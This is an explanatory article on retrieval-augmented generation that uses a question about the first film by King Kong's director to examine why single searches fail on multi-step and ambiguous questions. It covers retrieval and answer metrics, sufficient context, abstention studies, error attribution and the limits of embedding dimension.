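# Retrieval-augmented generation on underspecified and multi-step questions: why it fails, and what splitting the question and searching with candidate answers can repair

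## How a language model answers from retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using search results. A search picks passages from a collection of documents, such as an encyclopedia, a company's files or the open web. The model receives these passages together with the question and writes an answer.

Without retrieval, a language model can draw only on its parameters, the numbers set by training, which hold nothing about a client's files or yesterday's news. When a model lacks a fact, it often produces a false one in the same confident tone. In the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that further training on new documents often doesn't solve this problem, because it requires access to the parameters, which many developers withhold, and can damage the model's existing abilities.

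Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They joined a retriever, which ranks passages for a query, to a generator, the language model that writes the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, their system matched the reference answer exactly 44.5% of the time. The best model in their comparison that answered from memory alone reached 36.6%, even though it had 11 billion parameters and their generator had 400 million.

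Most of those questions ask for one short fact, and one good passage is enough to answer them. Other questions need facts from several documents, or leave out something the asker had in mind. A single search works badly for these questions, so researchers have tried to improve the basic pipeline by splitting the question into sub-questions and by searching with a guessed answer.

### One pass through the pipeline

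Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages, because whole documents are too long to rank and to give to the model. Lewis and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Cutting at a fixed length is fast, but it can split an idea between two passages. A passage from deep inside an article may open with "the film" and never include the film's title.

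When a query arrives, the retriever ranks the passages. The older method is keyword retrieval, usually with a formula called BM25, which scores each passage by the words it shares with the query. Rare words like "Kong" add a lot to the score, and common words like "the" add almost nothing. BM25 takes little compute and handles names well, but it misses paraphrases. If a query asks how a film "was received", those words add nothing to the score of a passage saying that "critics praised" it.

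Dense retrieval was designed to address that gap. A neural network called the embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The query is also turned into a vector, and the retriever ranks passages by how close their vectors are to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it is 0. Lewis and colleagues used the dot product without the division.

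Dense retrieval is more common today, but Tang and colleagues cite a study in which off-the-shelf BM25 outperformed three popular dense retrievers at finding text for a language model. Since the two methods tend to fail on different passages, many systems use hybrid retrieval, which runs both and merges the rankings. Some also add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each passage together and reorders the initial results.

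The retriever passes only the top k passages to the generator, where k is a number the designer picks, often 5 or 10. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) writes the score used to rank documents as sim(E(q), E(d)), where q is the query, d is a document and E is the embedding model, and writes the generator's input as (q, d₁, …, dₖ). The 2020 system instead paired the question with each passage separately and blended the resulting predictions, giving more weight to passages the retriever had scored higher. The default now is to paste the question and all k passages into one prompt, which works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt.

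The generator then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the question, the passages and the text so far. Nothing in this procedure restricts the model to the content of the passages. Lewis and colleagues found that their system used both the passages and its memory, meaning what it had learned in training. When it wrote about a novelist, a passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the word "Sun", but the passage's influence then faded because the generator could complete the title from memory. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question, the system was still right 11.8% of the time, an advantage over a system that can only copy from passages, which would get none right. But the model also keeps answering when the search has failed, and in that test most of those answers were wrong.

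### The King Kong question

The question "How was the first film by the director of King Kong received?" is hard in three ways, even though it looks like something one could type into a search box.

The question "Who directed *King Kong*?" is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something needed to tell which answer the asker wants. Three major films are called *King Kong*, and they have different directors.

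| *King Kong* of | Directed by | First film | Reception of that first film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Merian C. Cooper and Ernest B. Schoedsack | *Grass* (1925), a documentary about nomads in Persia | *The New York Times* found it unusual and remarkable |
| 1976 | John Guillermin | *High Jinks in Society* (1949), directed with Robert Jordan Hill; *Torment* (1950), directed alone | *Kine Weekly*, a trade paper, liked both; the *Monthly Film Bulletin* complained of clichés in *Torment* |
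| 2005 | Peter Jackson | *Bad Taste* (1987), a low-budget horror comedy | Mixed reviews, later a cult following |

"First film" is also ambiguous. Guillermin had made documentaries in France before either of the films in the table, and a short film that Jackson made as a teenager ran on New Zealand children's television in the 1970s. The table uses each director's first credited feature-length film, which still leaves two candidates for Guillermin.

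The question is also multi-step (often called multi-hop in the literature) because answering it requires several facts, usually from different documents. The steps go from the film to its director, from the director to his first film, and from that film to its reviews. The names that link the steps, such as Peter Jackson and *Bad Taste*, are called bridge entities, and the question contains none of them.

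Finally, the question calls for a long answer, not just a year or a name. Even for Jackson alone, a fair reply has to report that *Empire* gave *Bad Taste* three stars out of five, that *Time Out* did not think it worth watching, and that its reputation later improved. A reply covering all three directors runs to several paragraphs.

Suppose a system searches once, using the question as written. The top results would probably be about *King Kong* itself. The 1933 film is the first in its series, so a passage about it can match "first film", "director" and "King Kong". A passage about its reviews also matches "received". Reviews of the 2005 version would rank high for similar reasons, and so might an entry on Carl Denham, the fictional film director in the story.

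A passage that introduces *Grass* has some chance of being retrieved, since it may well mention that the same pair later made *King Kong*. The reviews have a much smaller chance. Critics reviewed *Grass* eight years before the first *King Kong*, *Torment* 26 years before Guillermin's, and *Bad Taste* well before Jackson's, so they had no reason to mention a giant ape.

The generator would then have passages praising the wrong film. It would probably answer that *King Kong* opened in New York in March 1933 to rave reviews. That is true, and the passages support it, but it answers a different question. As Tang and colleagues observe, the basic pipeline retrieves and writes only once, so it cannot recover from a bad first query or request more evidence.

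### Scoring the search

A wrong answer may mean that the search missed the evidence, or that the model received it but did not use it. To tell which happened, researchers score the retriever separately, on questions for which someone has marked the needed passages.

Recall at k is the share of the needed passages that appear in the top k results. Suppose the asker means Jackson's film and each step needs one passage: one that identifies the director, one that identifies *Bad Taste* as his first feature, and one with its reviews. If the top five results include only the first of these, recall at 5 is 1/3. If the passage on *Bad Taste* turns up at rank 14, recall at 20 is 2/3, but the question still can't be answered because the reviews are missing. A reply that covers all three directors needs nine passages, at one per step, so even a perfect retriever can't get recall at 5 above 5/9.

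Raising k helps, but longer inputs take more compute, and models make poorer use of a passage when a lot of other text surrounds it. The order of the passages therefore matters, and recall ignores it. NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain) takes order into account. In its simplest form, a relevant passage at rank r contributes 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 at rank 1 and 0.5 at rank 3. The score is the sum of these contributions over the top ten results, divided by the highest possible sum, so a perfect ranking scores 1. With three needed passages, the highest sum is 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13. A list that has one of them at rank 1 and lacks the other two scores 0.47. If that passage is at rank 3 instead, the score drops to 0.23, while recall at 10 stays at 0.33.

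### Scoring the answer

*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2025) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A claim is faithful if it follows from the retrieved passages, and factual if it is true, whether or not the passages support it.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a search returns two passages. An encyclopedia entry on the 2005 *King Kong* names Peter Jackson as the director, and a fan's web page wrongly says that Jackson's *Bad Taste* won a prize at the 1989 New Zealand Film and Television Awards. The model uses these passages to write, "Peter Jackson directed King Kong. His first feature film was Bad Taste. It won a prize at the 1989 New Zealand Film and Television Awards."

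| Claim in the answer | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson directed *King Kong* | Yes | Yes, for the 2005 film |
| *Bad Taste* was his first feature | No, neither passage has this | Yes |
| *Bad Taste* won a prize in 1989 | Yes, the fan page has it | No, it won nothing |

The answer is also weak on completeness, which is how much of the needed content it contains. It reports no reviews, though the question was about reception, and it omits the other two *King Kong*s. Its first sentence alone would be faithful and factual but useless to the person who asked.

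Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of fault, which causes confusion. Some count every claim that the passages do not support. By that standard, the true statement about Jackson's first feature in the table is a hallucination, and the false statement about the prize is not. Fadeeva and colleagues object to this and reserve the word for false claims, which reverses both classifications. Their definition suits a reader who mainly wants the truth. A reader who has to check an answer against its sources also has reason to mind unsupported claims, because nothing in the passages confirms them. To interpret a study's hallucination rate, one needs to know which definition it used.

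The distinction also helps to trace an error. Fadeeva and colleagues write the chance that a claim is true as a sum:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

Suppose 80% of a model's claims are faithful to the retrieved passages and 95% of those are true, while only 60% of the unfaithful claims are true. Then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.76 + 0.12, so 88% of all claims are true. The first product falls when the passages are wrong, or when the model takes the wrong name from a correct passage. The second depends on the model's memory. A model can therefore be wrong fairly often without any fault in the passages.

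Long answers have to be scored claim by claim, since a single score would hide the mix of true and false claims. Fadeeva and colleagues had a small Llama model answer 76 questions at length and extracted 1,782 claims, about 23 per answer. GPT-4o, with access to web search, then labeled each claim. About 90% of its "true" labels were correct, but only about 40% of its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were, so people checked all the claims with those two labels by hand. For the Llama answers, this raised the accuracy of the labels from 78% to 91%.

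## How far the quality of retrieval limits the truth of the answer

How far retrieval limits the answer depends on how often a model answers correctly with the right passages and how often it does so without them. Developers often call retrieval the bottleneck of RAG, meaning that the answers would be right if the search found the right passages. The King Kong question seems to support this, because a model given only passages about the giant ape can hardly report how critics received *Bad Taste*. But the same model might fail even when given the reviews, or might answer correctly without them, from its training.

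### Accuracy with and without sufficient context

Retrieved passages are sufficient context if they contain enough information to answer the question. Call the chance of that s, and let a and b be the model's accuracy with and without sufficient context. The chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model answers correctly 85% of the time when the context is sufficient (a = 0.85) and 20% of the time when it isn't (b = 0.2). If the context is sufficient for 60% of questions (s = 0.6), accuracy is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.59. If a better retriever raises s to 0.8, accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.72. Each percentage point added to s raises accuracy by a − b percentage points, which is 0.65 here, and even a perfect retriever would only bring accuracy to 0.85. Retrieval is the main limit when s is low and a is far above b.

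*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and defines context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. The test doesn't require knowing the true answer, so a running system can use it too. But sufficient context can be false. The fan page that wrongly lists a prize for *Bad Taste* would be sufficient context for a question about the film's prizes.

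For a multi-step question, the retrieved passages must cover every step. *SURE-RAG* (2026) warns that relevant passages are not enough, since a search may find evidence for one step and miss another. For an ambiguous question, the passages must also contain enough information to tell the readings apart. Passages that cover all three directors, their first films and the reviews would meet that standard.

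Joren and colleagues first labeled by hand whether the passages supplied with 115 questions were sufficient to answer them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of these labels. Checking only whether the passages contained the reference answer gave 81% agreement. They then had Gemini label about 1,450 questions from three test sets. The passages were sufficient for 77% of questions in FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time and comes with hand-picked web pages. They were sufficient for only about 45% in MuSiQue, whose questions chain two to four steps, and for a similar share in HotpotQA, which mixes single-step and multi-step questions.

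GPT-4o's accuracy on these test sets gives values for a and b:

| Test set | Accuracy with sufficient context (a) | Accuracy without it (b) | Gap (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 89.1% | 44.1% | 45.0 points |
| MuSiQue | 83.4% | 61.4% | 22.0 points |
| HotpotQA | 71.9% | 59.5% | 12.4 points |

On HotpotQA, ten more points of s would thus add only about 1.2 points of accuracy, against 4.5 on FreshQA. The gain on HotpotQA is small because b is so high. Joren and colleagues found several ways that models answer correctly even when the passages are insufficient. Some questions allow only yes or no, so a guess succeeds half the time. Sometimes the passages supplied one step and the model filled in the other from its training, or it guessed the intended reading of an ambiguous question. In other cases the model could produce the whole answer without the passages, and a few labels were wrong.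 Most of these ways don't work when the answer is in a company's private files, so retrieval probably matters more there than these test sets suggest.

Even the measured gap may overstate what better retrieval would achieve, because a and b come from different questions. The questions with insufficient context may be harder, so the model might still answer them less accurately than the others even if a better search found the passages they need.

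### Wrong answers in place of abstentions

The formula counts a wrong answer and "I don't know" as the same failure. They are very different for the reader, so Joren and colleagues counted them separately. The results below are for the 115 hand-labeled questions. "Wrong" means the answer did not match the reference answer, so wrong answers here measure hallucination in the sense of false claims.

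| Model | Sufficient context: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient context: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% / 4.8% / 17.5% | 7.7% / 73.1% / 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

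When the context was insufficient, the models most often abstained, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two most accurate with sufficient context, still answered wrongly more than a third of the time. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so one question moves these figures by about two percentage points. On the three larger test sets, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on multi-step questions.

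Adding passages also made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Joren and colleagues suspect that any context raises a model's confidence. They tried to correct this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to some questions with insufficient context, but its abstentions on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%. They had more success with a separate filter that combined a sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence and withheld the least promising answers. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10%.

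All the models in that study date from 2024, and later work shows that the problem persists in newer ones. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models on 20 datasets. The models recognized nearly all the questions they should have declined in one dataset but almost none in another, and they often gave definite answers to questions that lacked necessary information.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 newer models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, using search over the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. The test had 700 questions answerable from that version and 300 about features that the wiki documented only later, such as copper horse armor. On those 300, a model passed if it said that it lacked the information. It failed if it invented an answer or said that the item did not exist, since an old wiki cannot establish that.

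Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models abstained on 17.1% of these questions without retrieval and on 56.4% after one search. Joren and colleagues saw the reverse, with passages making models less likely to abstain. The difference may lie in the questions. Those that Joren and colleagues used have known answers, so a related passage can encourage a good guess. In *DeclineCraft* the answer was missing from the wiki and, as far as the authors could check, from the models' training data too. A passage that lists every type of horse armor except copper makes it easy to see that the answer is missing.

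More retrieval then undid part of the gain. When the model could request up to two more rounds of search, correct abstentions fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered correct abstentions, as did rewriting the query and reranking the results. In one case, a model declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, searched again, found a passage on the Magma Cube and answered from that. A system makes the same substitution when it lacks reviews of *Bad Taste* and reports those of *King Kong* instead.

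Other advances do not solve the problem either. Larger models in Thakur and colleagues' test answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly linked to correct abstention. Models trained specifically to abstain got worse in other ways. One 3-billion-parameter model's correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3% after such training, but it then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured this opposite error, abstaining when the passages suffice, and found a rate of 12% even for a large Qwen3 reasoning model.

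Instructing a model to abstain helps only with some kinds of bad context. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages, one of which had been altered to replace the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. Telling the models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The altered context counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition because it supports a plausible answer, so a sufficiency check would let it through.

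For a long answer, the retrieved context may be sufficient for some parts but not others. If a search returns the reviews of Jackson's first film but nothing on Guillermin's, the model should answer one part of the question and admit the gap in another. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that earlier tests of insufficient context, including the one by Joren and colleagues, score a single answer per question and so cannot capture this. The formula has the same limitation, because it counts context as either sufficient or not.

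### Why studies blame different stages

Another way to test the bottleneck claim is to sort wrong answers by cause. The results vary widely. In *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 200 wrong answers on HotpotQA from their system ThreadRAG, which links segments of retrieved text into a graph and passes the most relevant ones to the model. They attributed 74.5% of the errors to retrieval, 21% to the language model and 4.5% to the selection of segments from the graph.

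Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FAIR-RAG*, also examined 200 errors, 50 from each of four test sets. Their system searches in rounds and checks after each one whether the evidence is complete. They attributed 32.5% of the errors to retrieval, 31% to generation, 24.5% to the check on the evidence, and 12% to the steps that write queries and filter results.

Part of the disagreement comes from different error categories. FAIR-RAG's search sometimes stops before finding a needed passage because its check wrongly classifies the evidence as complete. ThreadRAG has a similar check, but Li and colleagues had no category for its mistakes and may have counted them as retrieval failures. Counting all errors made before the final answer brings the shares much closer, to 69% for FAIR-RAG and 79% for ThreadRAG. This count is crude because it includes cases in which FAIR-RAG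 retrieved the right passage but its check misread it.

The source of errors also depends on the type of question. On TriviaQA, a set of mostly single-step trivia questions, retrieval accounted for 47% of FAIR-RAG's errors. On the three multi-step sets, the evidence check's share of errors rose to between 28% and 32%. Aghajani Asl and colleagues also found that retrieval failed mainly because the collection did not contain the fact, which no better query or ranking can repair.

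Even with identical categories and questions, the strength of the generator would shift the blame. The share of errors that occur with insufficient context is

(1 − s)(1 − b) / [(1 − s)(1 − b) + s(1 − a)]

With s = 0.8, a = 0.85 and b = 0.2, this fraction is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or 57%. If a weaker generator lowers a to 0.6, the fraction falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or 33%, with the same retriever. A team with a strong generator will therefore tend to conclude that retrieval is the problem.

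The rule for attributing errors has a similar effect. *RAGExplorer* (2026) checks the stages in a fixed order, assigns each error a single cause and treats retrieval as successful once it has found 70% of the evidence. If a question needs three passages and retrieval finds two (67%), the error counts as a retrieval failure. If it needs four and retrieval finds three (75%), the error is attributed to the generator, even though one passage is missing in both cases.

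Many errors have more than one cause. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe 16 types of error and note that early ones often lead to later ones. In one of their examples, someone asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The software had cut the text after the sentence that named the Philippines, so the passage with the answer mentioned only "the country". The retriever missed that passage, and the model gave a vague answer about location and climate. One could blame the cutting, the retriever or the model.

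Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested whether such diagnoses can be trusted. They planted a fault at a known step of three-step questions, let the system continue, and checked whether diagnostic methods could locate the fault. One method, based on which of the needed passages the search had found, attributed 96% of failures to the first step. When the fault was at the second or third step, a language model acting as judge and a method that tried out repairs each located it less than half the time.

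The 74.5% and 32.5% figures each describe one system under one set of rules, so neither applies to RAG in general. They also overstate how much better retrieval would help, since a model given the right passage can still get the answer wrong.

### When the right passage does not help

How often a model uses an answer that retrieval has found depends heavily on the model. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested models on 756 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a passage containing the answer placed at the top of the search results. The largest model, a Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, answered only 14.6% of the questions that it could not answer without retrieval. With ordinary dense retrieval, it answered 8% of them.

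The passages also led the model to get wrong some questions that it had answered correctly from memory. It still got 58.4% of these right with the correct passage and 48.8% with ordinary results. Pandey combines gains and losses in a sum much like the formula above. The model knew 18.5% of the answers, so ordinary retrieval changed its accuracy by 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, a net loss of about 3 points. When the correct passage was guaranteed, accuracy rose by 4.2 points.

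These figures probably make small models look worse than they are. Pandey required an exact match with the reference answer, but a looser standard raises the 14.6% to about 21%. A passage that contains the answer's words does not always give enough context to answer the question, especially in HotpotQA, where questions can need two passages. The "known" questions also start at 100% by definition, so their score can only fall. Still, most of the failures were not near misses. In 61% of the 7-billion-parameter model's errors, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in another 24% the model refused or hedged.

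Size alone does not explain this. Lewis and colleagues' generator was far smaller than Pandey's largest model, but they trained it to answer from retrieved passages. Pandey used general-purpose models without such training. In *DeclineCraft*, where many of the models are larger and newer, retrieved text helped far more, raising average accuracy on answerable questions from 24.3% to 68.5%. The search found the passage with the answer for 91% of those questions. If the models did no better on the remaining 9% than without retrieval, a was about 0.73, and a perfect search would have added only about four points.

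Irrelevant passages can make a model's answers worse than if it had retrieved nothing. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2-13B who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*. It answered correctly from memory, but answered incorrectly when given a passage about an actor named Jason who plays a different character. Random passages lowered accuracy on all five test sets. The top Google result raised accuracy on three sets and lowered it on the other two, whose questions, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a rhinoceros, require steps they don't state.

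Yoran and colleagues tried two ways to keep irrelevant passages from harming the answer. The first used a small model to discard passages that didn't support the answer, which prevented the harm but also removed useful passages. Fine-tuning on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages worked better, and about 1,000 examples were enough to train the model to ignore the irrelevant ones while still using the rest.

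To find out why such errors occur, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, traced how strongly each token of the question and the passages influenced the answer inside 8-billion-parameter models. In wrong answers, the influence passed through fewer intermediate steps than in correct ones and came mainly from a few tokens instead of many. The models also relied on text that only superficially resembled the question. Strengthening the question's influence during generation corrected some of the errors, which suggests that this pattern is a cause of them.

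### More passages, worse answers

Retrieving more passages is the simplest way to raise s, but these experiments suggest that it may lower a. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) measured both effects on 500 questions about short Wikipedia paragraphs. Coverage is the share of questions for which the search found text from the right paragraph. F1 measures how much the wording of the answer overlaps with that of the reference answer, from 0 to 1.

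| Passages retrieved | Coverage | Answer present in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 |

Coverage rose with every added passage, but answer quality peaked at three passages and then fell below its starting point. Dividing F1 by the share of prompts that contained the answer gives a rough estimate of a, if we ignore answers the model got right from memory. This estimate dropped from about 0.72 with three passages to 0.54 with five.

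The exact peak is weak evidence about current systems, because Muthyam used flan-t5-base, a small and old model, and cut its input off at 512 tokens. With five passages, the average prompt was already 470 tokens long. The question came after the passages, so the cut may have removed part of it in the longest prompts. Some of the decline could come from truncation rather than distraction.

In other systems, answers also get worse after a certain point, even without so tight a limit. FAIR-RAG gave its best answers to multi-step questions after two or three rounds of search, and a fourth round made them worse. On TriviaQA, every round after the first made its answers worse. Retrieval scores can thus improve while answers get worse, and in tests of complete pipelines these scores have shown almost no correlation with faithfulness.

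In the example at the start, raising s from 0.6 to 0.8 increased accuracy from 0.59 to 0.72, assuming a stayed at 0.85. If the extra passages distracted the model so much that a fell to 0.69, accuracy would fall back to 0.59. A method that finds the missing passages without adding many irrelevant ones avoids this trade-off.

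## Why one search misses the evidence for a multi-step question

A search that uses the question as written often finds the passage for the first step and misses the passages for later ones. *SHREK* (2026) describes a retrieval system built on a graph of facts. In 32 of the 42 cases where this system refused to answer a MuSiQue question, it had found the first needed passage but not the second. The second passage shared few words with the question and ranked below irrelevant passages on similar topics.

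### The question does not contain the bridge entity

Adding a year to the King Kong question removes one difficulty, since the director of the 2005 *King Kong* can only be Peter Jackson. The three needed passages might then read like this:

| Step | Passage | Words shared with the question, apart from common ones like "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed it? | "*King Kong* is a 2005 film by the director Peter Jackson" | King, Kong, 2005, film, director |
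| What was his first film? | "Jackson's first feature was the horror comedy *Bad Taste*" | first |
| How did critics receive it? | "*Empire* gave *Bad Taste* three stars out of five" | none |

Keyword retrieval would rank the first passage high but would be very unlikely to find the last. Dense retrieval can match "received" with "three stars", but an encyclopedia describes reviews of thousands of films, and nothing in the question distinguishes the reviews of *Bad Taste* from the rest.

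An ordinary retriever scores each candidate passage c against the question q alone, which *BridgeRAG* (2026) writes as s(q, c). But the right passage for the second step also depends on the bridge passage b, which reveals the bridge entity. *BridgeRAG* therefore ranks second-step passages by s(q, b, c). A single search can't do this because it has not yet found b.

Bacellar (2026) measured how much the missing name matters in *Regime-Conditional Retrieval*. For each two-step question, Bacellar ranked candidate passages once by their closeness to the question and once by their closeness to the bridge passage. The rankings were compared by AUC, the chance that the needed second passage scores higher than a random other candidate. For comparisons such as "Which of Person A or Person B was born earlier?", which contain both names, ranking by the question gave an AUC 0.65 higher than ranking by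 the bridge passage. For questions like "What nationality is the director of Film X?", which don't name the director, ranking by the bridge passage gave an AUC 0.11 higher than ranking by the question.

Bacellar then added to the search the sentence that names the bridge entity, giving it a quarter of the total weight, whenever a small classifier predicted that this would help. On MuSiQue, where no question in the test contained the second entity's name, recall at 5 for the second passage rose from 64.4% to 69.6%. On HotpotQA it rose only from 85.6% to 86.7%, which could be due to chance.

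The 64.4% shows that a passage about an unnamed entity is harder to find but still findable. The figure is favorable, though, because it covers only questions for which the search had already found the first passage, and because the system ranked a pool of candidates instead of a whole encyclopedia.

### One vector for several needs

Even when the question contains every name the search needs, dense retrieval turns it into a single vector, which has to be close to several passages to retrieve them all. Ammann, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example "Which planet has more moons, Mars or Venus?" The answer may require one passage about each planet, but searching with the whole question often returns a general article about planets instead.

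A simplified two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. A passage about the moons of Mars has the vector (1, 0), a passage about Venus has (0, 1), and the question has (1, 1). The cosine similarity between the question and either passage is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A general article with the vector (1, 1) scores 1 and ranks above both.

If the question's vector is closer to one subject, for example (3, 1), the two similarities become 0.95 and 0.32. Dozens of passages on the stronger subject can then rank above the only passage on the weaker one. In the King Kong question, the stronger subject is probably the giant ape, because the title is the most distinctive part of the question.

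Real embedding models use far more dimensions and don't simply average the parts of a question. Ammann and colleagues argued from examples and did not measure how often one subject crowds out another, so there is less direct evidence for this cause than for the missing bridge entity.

### Misses compound

Suppose a question needs three passages, and each has a 0.8 chance of appearing in the top k. If these chances are independent, the search returns all three with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. A reply about all three *King Kong*s needs nine passages, and the probability of returning them all is 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13.

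Common scores may not show this, since average recall is 0.8 in both cases. Ammann and colleagues also report the share of questions with at least one needed passage in the top k. With three needed passages, that share would be 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 0.99, even though the search finds all three only about half the time.

Independence is an optimistic assumption for a single search. The passages must fit into the same k places, and a query vector that moves closer to one may move away from another, so finding one can make finding the others less likely. If each passage still has a 0.8 chance of being found, the probability of finding all three could fall as low as 0.4. But some questions are easy at every step, so their passages tend to be found together, which could raise the probability to at most 0.8.

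Assuming that every passage has the same chance of being found favors the search even more. If the chances were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, falling with each step away from *King Kong*, the search would find all three passages only 9% of the time.

Later steps do fare worse in practice. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, used a language model to judge whether the passages retrieved so far were enough to answer each step of the MuSiQue questions. They were enough for 68.5% of first steps, 43.7% of second steps, 30.7% of third steps and 18.5% of fourth steps. The first two figures cover the same 2,417 questions, while the last two cover only the longer ones. The system searched again at every step, so an early mistake could also spoil a later search. A single search would probably do worse, because it runs before any bridge entities have been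 found.

### The limit set by embedding dimension

A better embedding model can't guarantee that one search will rank all the needed passages first. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that once a collection is large enough, no model with a fixed number of dimensions can place the query vector to do this for every possible set of passages.

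Take a collection of n documents and suppose that, for every set of k of them, some query ranks exactly that set at the top. Suppose also that each document in the set outscores every document outside it by at least 2γ, so that small errors do not change the result. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

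Intuitively, each set of documents needs its own query vector. Two query vectors very close together give every document nearly the same score, so they return the same documents. Vectors that return different sets must therefore be at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions can hold only a limited number of them. The number of possible sets grows very fast as the sets get larger. A thousand documents form 499,500 pairs but about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

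With a million documents and γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the formula requires 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. The embedding models they tested have 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, so the theorem is a serious obstacle only for large sets.

The number of dimensions actually needed may be higher than the formula's minimum. Weller and colleagues also adjusted query and document vectors directly, without any text, to test whether every pair of documents could be retrieved. With 18 dimensions, some pairs could not be retrieved once there were about 100 documents, although the formula's minimum for that many documents is only 4 dimensions. Extrapolating from runs with at most 45 dimensions, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for all pairs among 4 million documents. The Wikipedia collection that Lewis and colleagues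 used is larger, with 21 million passages.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that the dimension needed for the best possible margin grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. They also found that a different training objective succeeded with far fewer dimensions.

### The LIMIT dataset

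To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It contains 1,000 queries, such as "Who likes apples?", and 50,000 short profiles of made-up people, each listing just under 50 things the person likes. Exactly two profiles answer each query. All the answers come from a group of 46 profiles, which form 1,035 pairs, so almost every pair in the group is the right answer to one of the 1,000 queries.

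| Retriever | Recall at 2 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, with one vector per token | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever, with one vector per text | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embedding, with one vector per text | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding, with one vector per text | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Even on a smaller version with only the 46 profiles, the best single-vector model put 54.3% of the right profiles in the top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 at once, got all 1,000 queries right.

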